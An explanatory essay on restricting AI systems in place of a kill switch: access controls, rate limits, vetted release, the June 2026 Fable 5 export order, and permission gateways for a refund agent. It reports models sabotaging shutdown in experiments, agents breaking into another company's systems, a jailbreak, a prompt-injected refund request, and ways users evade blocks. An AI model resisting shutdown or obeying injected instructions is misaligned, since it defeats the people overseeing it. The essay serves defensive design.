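# Alternatives to an AI kill switch: limiting a system's access, permissions, networks and copies

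## What a kill switch is and why stopping a model may not stop its effects

A kill switch is a mechanism that halts a system quickly in an emergency, in place of its normal shutdown. Escalators, trains and chemical plants all have some form of kill switch. In 2026 politicians and AI companies took up the idea for AI. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill introduced in the US Congress that July, would require the largest developers to keep such a mechanism ready. An AI system affects the world through things outside the model: the service that offers it, the accounts it can use, the business processes that carry out its decisions, the networks it can reach and the computers it runs on. People can restrict each of these separately, often without switching anything off.

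### The parts of a running system

An online shop might use an AI system to answer complaints and pay refunds. The system's model is stored as a file of learned numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. The shop doesn't have the file. An AI company keeps it on its own servers and sells access to the model. On a busy day, two hundred copies of the model may be working through complaints at once, and each running copy is called an instance.

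A model alone only produces output. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, defines an agent as a model plus software that runs a loop: plan a step, act with the available tools, observe the result, repeat. In the shop, the model receives a complaint and the order record and outputs a request to refund thirty dollars. The surrounding program sends the request to a payment company. To do this, the program needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to the payment company that the holder may move the shop's money. A deployment is the model in a setting like this one, with its customers, tools, permissions and hardware. A deployment's reach is the range and scale of the effects it can have.

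A model and the program that carries out its requests can be stopped separately. A model asked to send an email "emits a request and nothing more", the legal scholar Oren Perez writes in *The Law of Stop* (2026). The program, which is conventional software, holds the account and sends the email. If the payment company cancels the credential, refunds stop, whatever the model outputs. So the shop might want to stop at least two different things, and two different companies control them.

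### Emergency stops in industry

The familiar industrial kill switch is a red button that cuts a machine off as fast as possible, even if that damages the machine. Designers make it simple enough for a panicking bystander to use, but someone still has to notice the hazard and press it. Refineries and chemical plants automate that step with a safety instrumented system, in which sensors, a logic unit and shutdown valves bring the plant to a defined safe state once a measured condition, such as pressure, crosses a threshold. In a common design, as Perez describes it, a loss of power or signal also drives the plant towards the safe state, so a cut cable shuts the plant down instead of leaving it unprotected. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the international standard for these systems, covers their specification, design, installation, operation and maintenance.

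*Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, lists automatically ending a hazard and preventing actions that might start one as separate functions of a plant's controls. Most alternatives to an AI kill switch are closer to prevention.

An industrial kill switch works because the plant is a single installation in a known location, and engineers have decided in advance what state it should be in when stopped. "In a factory, it's one big switch," said Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*). Nitzberg called an AI kill switch "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

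Even in industry, a safe stopped state is hard to guarantee. Halting a chemical process abruptly can cause the release that operators feared, because the running process keeps heat and pressure in check. Machinery standards therefore distinguish between cutting power immediately and bringing a machine to a controlled stop before cutting power. A stopped machine can also start moving again. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train for the night above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, relying partly on air brakes. Firefighters responding to a fire in the lead locomotive shut down its engine, as the railway's instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and forty-seven people died. Perez points out that regulators responded with rules for securing stopped trains. Halting an AI agent mid-task raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. For example, the agent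 may have sent a refund but not yet recorded it in the order.

### Which conditions fail for AI

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that people who say someone can always switch the computer off are assuming that someone can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components within reach, and interrupt it without creating a worse hazard. They grant that this is often true, particularly for a model on known infrastructure with well-tested procedures, but object that stopping a component may not stop the process it belongs to. The paper concerns human extinction, but the argument also applies to smaller cases such as the refund agent.

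Suppose customers find a phrasing that gets them refunds for goods they never bought. Closing one conversation stops only one of the two hundred instances. The others have the same weights and instructions, so they have the same flaw. If the shop's software starts new copies whenever the queue grows, it will replace any copy that somebody stops. The copies can also be in different places. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) notes that powerful systems run across many computers, with no single plug to pull. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of physically locating an agent among the reasons US authorities could not rely on a fast power cut.

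The shop also lacks what Reid and colleagues call "unilateral reach", the position of an organisation that governs every agent in a system and can act on the whole of it. The AI company runs the model, a cloud firm may host the program, and the payment company moves the money. Each can stop its own part. If the shop's agent also deals with a supplier's agent, the shop can withdraw its own agent but has no power over the supplier's.

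Stopping the agent prevents further damage but does not undo the effects it has already had on other systems and people. Refunds have reached bank accounts. A stock system may have recorded returns that never happened and cancelled an order from the wholesaler, and an employee may have acted on a message. Perez calls such effects the blind spot of stop because a halt at any point in the system fails to reverse them. Requests that the model issued just before the halt may also still go through.

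People who depend on a system are slow to stop it even when they can. If the shop dismissed its complaints staff when it brought in the agent, switching the agent off leaves thousands of customers with nobody to talk to. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation can keep full legal authority and physical access and still find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Spare capacity makes stopping easier if it is a few trained employees who can take over, but harder if it is a standby copy of the faulty agent. Sienicki and Sienicki combine these considerations into a function for "intervention capacity", whose terms cover locating, observing and isolating the process, having authority over it, depending on it and having a fallback. The function is best read as a checklist. They say it is not a calibrated index, and it does not show which term matters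 most.

Perez offers some rough evidence on that. Two language models from different laboratories coded about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and they found no stop at all in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis. Where a stop was possible but nobody made one, the missing element for informational and economic harms was mostly legal or institutional, because somebody could have intervened but nobody had clear authority. For physical harms and for agents, the missing element was mostly technical capacity. An incident database records what people chose to report, so the proportions may not apply to AI systems in general.

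AI agents also differ from industrial machines in that they sometimes act against their own switches. Perez reviews experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, the standing text that ranks above the user's messages, made most models more likely to resist. These set-ups were contrived, and in a benchmark of ordinary, benign scenarios the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16 per cent, among the lowest for the kinds of misbehaviour it covered. Where a switch sits matters more for its design than the exact rate of resistance, because a model may not follow an instruction to stop, whereas a cancelled credential takes effect at the payment company.

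### CSET's scheme: levels, owners and actions

In November 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a scheme for choosing where to intervene (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*). It divides possible interventions into levels, from the hardware and physical infrastructure that run a system up to the software and communications through which it acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", or control owners, who are the people or organisations technically able to carry out the restriction. They need not be the system's developer or own the technology.

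At every level, the action can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader actions cause more collateral disruption, so the right choice depends on the incident. For a malicious customer of a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest measures such as filtering the customer's network address or restricting access to the service. If an agent has left its contained environment without its operator's knowledge, the response may require several broader measures at once and more coordination among the organisations responsible for them.

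Under the scheme, people work through several questions before anyone gives an order. Where does the incident originate? Which mechanism or combination of mechanisms will halt it with the least disruption? Who owns that mechanism, and how can they be reached? How will anyone verify that it worked? A business that doesn't already know who at the payment company can cancel a credential on a Sunday night will spend the first half-hour of the incident finding out.

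Perez gives a similar list of six places where someone can halt a running agent. They apply to the refund agent as follows.

| Where the halt falls | Usual control owner | What may continue at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | AI company | Refunds already requested |
| The program's access to tools and services | The shop | Retries, or the same payment by another route |
| The server that runs the program | The shop or its cloud provider | The program, if it starts again elsewhere |
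| The servers that run the model | AI company | The program, with requests already issued |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Everything, if the only control is over who may buy chips |
| The electricity supply | Utility or data centre | All effects outside the building; the cut may also corrupt the logs |

The shop controls two of the six, and one of those only if it runs its own server. But it can cut the program's access to payments on its own, and that comes closest to what the shop needs.

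### A rough formula for the loss

How much a given restriction is worth depends on numbers that a business can at least estimate. The formula below is an illustration only, and nobody has fitted it to data:

*loss before containment = instances × actions per minute × expected loss per action × containment time in minutes*

Containment time runs from the first harmful action until a restriction takes effect, so it includes detection, decision and execution. Suppose each of the 200 instances pays six refunds a minute, and one refund in ten is wrong and costs the shop $50. The expected loss is $5 per refund, or 200 × 6 × $5 = $6,000 a minute. If the shop needs 40 minutes to contain the problem, the expected loss is $240,000.

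Each factor has its own controls. A cap on the number of copies lowers the first. A rate limit lowers the second, and a limit of one refund a minute per instance would reduce the loss to 40,000 dollars. A maximum refund, or human approval above some amount, lowers the third. If no wrong refund can exceed twenty dollars, the expected loss per refund falls to at most two dollars and the total to at most 96,000. Using both limits reduces the total to at most 16,000 dollars without anyone having to detect a problem.

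A kill switch can shorten only part of containment time. If the forty minutes consist of twenty-five for detection, ten for decision and five for execution, a switch that acts instantly saves five minutes, or 30,000 dollars. The rest depends on monitoring and on people. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026 and lay caught in its steps for more than twenty minutes while riders walked past a marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign urging riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. A button was there both times, but two incidents prove little about the campaign.

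Making stopping the default can shorten the decision. Axios reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, the company adopted a rule that responders to a serious alert must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within thirty minutes. London's Metropolitan Railway applied the same idea in its 1898 rules, which required a driver who ran over a warning detonator and then saw no further signal to treat its absence as a danger signal. Thirty minutes is still a long time for a fast system, and at the shop's rate of loss it would cost 180,000 dollars.

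The factors also interact, which the multiplication doesn't show. A slower agent, for example, can be harder to notice. Suppose the shop's alarm goes off when wrongful refunds reach 150,000 dollars, the amount lost in the first twenty-five minutes. Halving the refund rate then doubles the time to detection, so the loss is 195,000 dollars instead of the 120,000 the formula predicts.

Correlated errors change the result more. The expected loss of five dollars assumes that one in ten refunds is wrong. But all the instances run the same model, so a trick that works on one will probably work on the rest, and once it spreads, nearly every refund may be wrong. At fifty dollars each, the same forty minutes would cost 2.4 million dollars. Some losses also can't be sensibly priced per action. The shop can try to recover a refund, but if the agent could also delete customer records and no backup existed,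 a single action in the first second would do all the damage, and faster containment would not help.

### Why keep a kill switch anyway

A kill switch can still be useful where one company runs the servers, because stopping a model there can be easy. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cut-off switch is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, and that local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far. Vermeer thought a worldwide shutdown would be almost impossible. Open-weight models are the clearest case where no single operator holds all the copies, because anyone may download and run them.

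A switch also covers faults that nobody foresaw. A limit on refunds doesn't stop an agent from sending customers each other's addresses, but a person can halt the agent without understanding why it is doing so. There is also a case for building the switch before it is needed. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," argues Representative Ted Lieu, one of the bill's two sponsors.

Kill-switch products already include narrower controls. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells one that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account, and that blocks the credentials the agent needs, according to Axios. The company says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes the general design as a control outside the model's reasoning loop, where the agent cannot override it,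 and warns that it can also interrupt legitimate work. Access to the switch also needs protection. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's.

Vermeer's larger doubt was whether people would use a kill switch. Shutting a system down disrupts operations and puts its operator at a competitive disadvantage, and even where a switch is trivial to build, "the incentives are just not aligned" to use it. Halting all two hundred of the shop's instances on a busy Saturday because of a suspicion would be expensive. Suspending refunds for a few suspect accounts would cost very little, and the person on duty could do it at once.

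## Restricting who can use a model and what it will do for them

At the shop, the employee on duty can suspend refunds because the shop runs the program that pays them. The AI company can turn a customer away, slow their requests or change what the model will do for them, because every request to the model passes through its servers. These controls work only for a hosted model, which the developer or a cloud partner runs and customers use over the internet.

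### How a hosted model answers a request

When someone complains, the shop's program sends the complaint and the order record to the AI company's API, an interface through which one program calls another. It attaches an account key, a long secret string that identifies the shop. The company's servers look up the key and check that the account is active, allowed to use the requested model and within its limits. A router then passes the request to an instance with spare capacity. The instance produces its answer a few characters at a time, and the servers send the answer back and add the cost to the shop's bill.

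A company can cancel a user's access key or hide a particular model from it. According to Particle's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber to Vetted Defenders in Limited Preview*, OpenAI offered a security-focused model under a name that worked only for approved keys, and any other key got a "not found" error. The company can also route a request to a different model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that if a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models of mid-2026, the user gets a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

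A provider can also interrupt an answer partway through. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes automated classifiers that check text for signs of misuse as the model writes. In higher-risk cases, the writing may pause while a larger model reviews the conversation. If that model classifies the output as disallowed, the user never receives it. Flagged activity can also lead to a review of the account's other conversations. An attacker and an engineer fixing a software flaw can ask much the same question about it, and a longer history helps to tell them apart.

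The AI company deals with the shop's key, not with the shop's customers. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) note in *Deployment corrections* that paying users are fairly easy to identify, but that identifying people who use an application built on the model is harder and may require the business in between to check identities and share data. If someone uses the complaint form to ask for malware, the AI company can block the answer, but the only account it can suspend is the shop's.

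### Deployment corrections

O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, use the term "deployment correction" for any restriction a developer applies to a model after release, from limiting one user to withdrawing the model. They argue that developers need these restrictions because tests before release will miss some dangers, and because a model can become more capable after release when users connect it to new tools. Developers can combine restrictions, for example by letting only outside auditors fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples).

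Blocking a user is the mildest correction. It takes effect at that account's next request, and other users don't notice. But the blocked person can often sign up again. The R Street Institute points out that registration takes an email address and a form, and a virtual private network (VPN), which relays traffic through another location, disguises where a user is. A blocked user can also send requests under the key of a reseller, a business that offers the model inside its own product. Blocking works best on people who make little effort to get around it and on organisations that cannot easily change their names.

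Rate limits reduce the harm that an unidentified user can do. The developer can cap the prompts an account may send per hour, the tool calls a model may make, or the number of applications that may run on the model. These caps are settings, so the developer can change them within minutes. O'Brien and colleagues describe an invented case in which a company raises its hourly cap and users find that agents can now work without stalling. Investigative journalists later discover that some of those agents are part of a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the cap only after this, exempting customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. It keeps the cap in place for several months while it identifies the culprits.

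Users can also get round a per-account cap by opening more accounts. If the limit is 100 prompts an hour, someone with ten accounts gets 1,000, unless the developer recognises that one person holds all ten. A cap also does little to prevent a harm that needs only one answer. The developer can instead shorten the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, which makes long tasks harder. A patient user can partly overcome this by splitting the task up and pasting in notes from the previous part.

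Disabling a tool or capability is more precise. The developer can switch off web browsing, remove fine-tuning, or filter out code that looks like malware. Switching off a tool that the developer provides is quick and dependable, but the shop's program brings its own tools, and what those can do depends on the credentials the shop has given it. Filters are slower to build, and they block some harmless outputs and miss some harmful ones. Training a model to refuse doesn't remove the underlying ability. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that such training only steers the model away from dangerous outputs, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past its safeguards.

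To limit the harm from jailbreaks, Anthropic sets Fable 5's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, which means programmers with ordinary questions get refusals. A jailbreak that gets past the filters will then often unlock only harmless work. Anthropic distinguishes these minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which extract one dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. By the end of June 2026 nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune.

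If a new version introduced the problem, the developer can move everyone back to the old one. Customers keep a working service, and the change can be fast if the old version is still running and works with their software. Reverting doesn't help if both versions have the flaw, so O'Brien and colleagues allow for withdrawing earlier versions too when nobody is sure which ones are safe.

Withdrawing the model stops everyone who reaches it through the service, including attackers whom nobody has identified. In another invented case from *Deployment corrections*, people use a leaked rival model to write attack prompts faster than a company can patch its filters. The company considers keeping its approved customers connected but decides against it because attackers could break into their accounts. In practice, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model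 after three days, before many businesses had come to rely on them. Once businesses rely on a model, withdrawing it can break their products and send them to a competitor, and in some industries it could lead to deaths. People who want to misuse the model can also switch to a competitor, so withdrawal is most effective when the model can do something its rivals cannot.

### Release to vetted users only

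A developer can also give access only to users it has approved individually. O'Brien and colleagues call the list of these users an allowlist. In an emergency, the developer can use it to cut off the public while keeping approved customers connected.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces which organisations were given access. The first twelve partners in the programme, called Glasswing, were US technology and financial firms whose systems controlled critical infrastructure. They were meant to find and patch their own flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic then admitted some 40 more US software companies in consultation with security agencies, and later gave the government a list of 111 further organisations, many of them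 overseas, which the government approved. It then told officials it had added about 50 more. If the lists did not overlap, the programme had grown from 12 organisations to more than 200 by June.

According to *The Washington Post*, one of the late additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm after the government asked. Cutting off one approved organisation is one of the easiest restrictions to apply, since both sides know exactly which account they mean. The dispute over who belonged on the list did more lasting damage by weakening security officials' trust in Anthropic shortly before the company released Fable 5.

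OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a much shorter list, with about 20 companies getting access at its launch on 26 June, Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology had asked for the staggered release, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case, Fortune (2026) noted. In its public statement, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. But in a memo to staff described by The Decoder, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". OpenAI did not disclose who the partners were or what kinds of organisation they were, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, so outsiders cannot tell what a company had to show to qualify.

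Both developers vetted organisations, but a bank on the list may have thousands of employees, and anyone who steals its key will look like the bank to the developer. Still, a developer with 20 or even 200 customers can phone one to investigate odd behaviour, which it could not do with millions.

### The export controls of June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to Glasswing partners. Both versions had become unavailable to all users by that Friday night.

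Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, and Amazon had told Anthropic. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, Herrera and Nolan report. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

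Accounts of the warning conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and took effect at once. Users lost access by about 10 p.m. Containment took roughly a day from Jassy's call, including less than five hours to carry out the written order.

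In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before making either model available abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reproduces a Bloomberg report that quotes the letter.

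Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak was the cause, but disputed its importance. The technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The model found several vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave that demonstration task to at least eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them succeeded. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outside experts reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, head of the firm Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. An open letter from security specialists, covered by Fortune (2026), argued that AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits at a superhuman level since the previous year. This is good evidence that the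 reported jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have, though it doesn't rule out a more dangerous jailbreak.

The jailbreak seems to have prompted the order without being the administration's only concern. An official told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set, and a source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic. According to the *Post*, officials at the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

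### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that such letters are fairly routine for chip makers selling to particular buyers in China. No earlier letter had covered access by every foreign national.

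Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Although this second rule concerns a short list of countries, Lutnick applied it to all countries, including Canada and Japan.

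The harder legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner types a prompt and gets an answer. Under the "deemed export" doctrine, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable 5 user receives neither the weights nor the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with cloud computing, which the department had treated as a service outside the regulations. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that took the same position. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill then before Congress, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

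The government's best reply may be that a foreign laboratory could copy some of Fable 5's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training a new model on its answers, a process called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds with an analogy from the regulations. They exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to something like the source. Given that exclusion, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make an answer a deemed export.

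Opinions differed on whether the order as a whole was legal. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein judged the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear, while Charlie Bullock of the institute LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Kessler said that such letters do not require the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications do. That helps explain how the government could act within a day of Jassy's call, and why nobody outside the Commerce Department had to test its reasoning first.

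### Why nationality could not divide the users

The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic cut them off too because it said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It knew its users' email addresses, network addresses and keys. A network address gives a rough location, and Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries. But location is a poor guide to nationality. The order barred a French engineer in Boston but not an American there, and their requests look identical. ISACA, an association for technology auditors, also says that restricting by place is technically simpler than restricting by citizenship, which requires knowing every user's identity.

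Checking passports would not have been enough either. The legal definition of a foreign person excludes lawful permanent residents, so Anthropic would also have needed immigration records. For business customers, it would have needed those records for every employee with access, and perhaps for everyone who used a product built on the model. Violations carried criminal penalties and there was no grace period, so it was safer to cut off too many people than too few.

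A developer can target a restriction only as precisely as its identity data allows. If it is ordered to exclude one group of users but cannot tell them apart from another group, it has to exclude both or neither. Better data allows more precise restrictions, but there is some way to evade restrictions based on any kind of data.

| What the developer knows | Finest group it can restrict | Common way round |
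|---|---|---|
| Email address and key | One account | A new account |
| Network address | People in roughly one place | A VPN |
| Contract with an organisation | That organisation and all its staff | An insider or a stolen key |
| Checked identity papers | A named person of known nationality | A permitted person passes the answers on |

The last weakness would have undermined the June order even if Anthropic had kept perfect records. The R Street Institute observes that nothing in the order stopped an American from asking Fable 5 a question and forwarding the answer to a foreigner.

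The same principle applied to the first step towards restoring access, on 26 June, when Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list "and their foreign national employees", and to Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 US companies and agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Anthropic had been unable to apply a citizenship test because it did not know the citizenship of, for example, a bank's programmers. Lutnick in effect replaced this with a test of whether the customer was on the list, which Anthropic could apply because it knew which accounts belonged to the bank.

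### What customers lost and how access returned

Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow jailbreak. Its other models kept working, so most customers could switch to a slightly weaker one if their software allowed it. If the shop's refund agent had been running on Fable 5 and couldn't switch models, complaints would have piled up from Friday night.

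Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, had developers in Canada whom the order barred from using the models. It sued the government on 23 June and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports. As a litigant, Legion had reason to describe the harm in strong terms, and it could still use Anthropic's older models. But the order also locked out Britain's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models for safety. CEPA, a policy institute, argued that the measure had hurt the people who defend computer systems against attack.

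*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers described Washington's power to shut off access as a "kill switch". According to Lawfare, a competitor, the Japanese laboratory Sakana, advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the US defence contractor Palantir recommended open-weight models to customers who wanted to control their own fate. If many customers follow that advice, the next order of this kind will affect fewer of them.

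Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by the Sunday after the shutdown, but talks had stalled by Tuesday. Mythos 5 partially returned on 26 June, and on 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 was back the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) explains that Anthropic had committed in return to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing present and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

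Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. Testers from the Commerce Department's own AI centre agreed that Fable 5's safeguards, both old and new, were extraordinarily strong. Since weaker models could already do what the technique had unlocked, the classifier probably made the world only a little safer. Anthropic could also have built it while Fable 5 was still running. The promise to give government testers earlier access to new models may prove more useful, because arguments like this one could then happen before hundreds of millions of people have the model.

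### Privacy, cost and unequal access

Anthropic could have obeyed the June order narrowly if it had known every user's nationality and residence status. To be ready for another such order, it would have to collect that information from everybody in advance, including the great majority who will never do anything wrong. It already stores people's conversations, and if it stored their passports too, a single break-in could expose both. Monitoring reduces privacy even when no identity papers are collected. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and says this carries "real costs for us with customers".

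The burden would also fall on businesses that build on a model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises both developers and their customers to consider internal controls on the nationality of AI users. Taken literally, that could lead the shop to ask a customer for a passport before giving a thirty-dollar refund for a broken kettle. OpenAI says it is working with large customers on customer-run safety controls and on ways to detect misuse while preserving privacy. A business might then confirm that it has checked a user without handing over the user's documents.

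Suppose a hypothetical developer has 200 million users, each identity check costs one dollar, and one legitimate user in a hundred fails because of an expired document or a bad photograph. The developer spends 200 million dollars and locks out two million legitimate users. If one user in 100,000 is malicious, there are 2,000 malicious users, and the determined ones will borrow or buy an account that has already passed. When malicious users are this rare, even a fairly accurate check will mostly inconvenience legitimate users.

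Vetting a short list avoids most of that work but is unfair in a different way. The first Glasswing partners were all American firms with critical systems. A small hospital or a foreign water company may face the same attackers but have no way to get on the list. OpenAI raised this objection to its own arrangement, writing that government-controlled access "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders". Attackers may not need the restricted model. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security firm ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that a weaker Claude model had been enough to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration.

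Making checks on users stricter for more dangerous capabilities seems better than checking everyone or admitting almost nobody. Anthropic's original release came close to this, since anyone with an ordinary account could use the filtered Fable 5, but only vetted organisations could use the less filtered Mythos 5. The weak point is the filter, because anyone who defeats it gets some of the restricted capability with only an email address. Still, a shop could use the model to answer complaints with just an account key and a payment card, while a firm that wanted it to probe its network for weaknesses would have to prove its identity.

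## Controlling what an AI agent is permitted to do

The AI company can refuse to answer the shop, but it has little control over what the shop does with an answer. The shop's program can pay a refund because the shop has given it the right to use the payment account. The shop can limit that right, divide it, set an end date for it or cancel it. It can do most of this in advance, so nobody has to notice and stop a refund that the agent has no right to pay.

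### One refund, step by step

A customer writes to a shop that a $30 kettle arrived broken, and an AI agent will handle the complaint. The customer service supervisor, who can approve refunds of up to $500, has already authorized the agent to refund up to $50 on orders from the past 30 days.

The shop's identity service, which records who may do what, issues the agent a token. This is a short signed file that lists the agent, the supervisor it acts for, the permitted actions and an expiry time. Any system with the identity service's public key can check the signature, which becomes invalid if someone changes $50 to $5,000 in the file. OAuth, a widely used standard for such tokens, also lets a calendar app read someone's appointments without learning their password.

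The model reads the complaint and outputs a request for a $30 refund. The program attaches the token and sends both to a gateway, a checkpoint that all the agent's requests must pass. The gateway verifies the signature and the expiry time, then checks the request against the shop's policy, which requires that the order is real, recent and not yet refunded, and that the amount is within the limit. If the request passes, the gateway forwards it to the payment company, which runs its own checks and can still refuse, for instance because the customer has closed the card. A log records the request, the agent, the supervisor, and the decisions of the gateway and the payment company.

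None of these checks depends on the model's reasoning. Suppose the complaint contains a hidden instruction to refund $900. The model may well obey this kind of attack, called a prompt injection, but the gateway would block the refund because it exceeds the $50 limit. The gateway would still allow a $45 refund for a kettle that works perfectly, because permissions limit the size of each mistake but don't detect mistakes below that limit.

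The gateway also has to be the only way to reach the payment company. If the program keeps a copy of the payment company's key in a settings file, an intruder who finds the file can bypass the gateway. It is safer to store the key in the gateway, so that the agent never holds it.

In this arrangement, the payment company has to trust the shop's claim about who sent the request. South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a form of delegation that outsiders can verify. The receiving service could confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person granted the permissions it is using. They think this needn't differ much from how a calendar app gets access today, although more autonomous software calls for more care.

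### Least privilege and separate identities

Least privilege means giving a user or agent only the permissions its present task needs. The refund agent needs to read the order in question and request a refund, but not to delete orders, change prices or read other customers' addresses.

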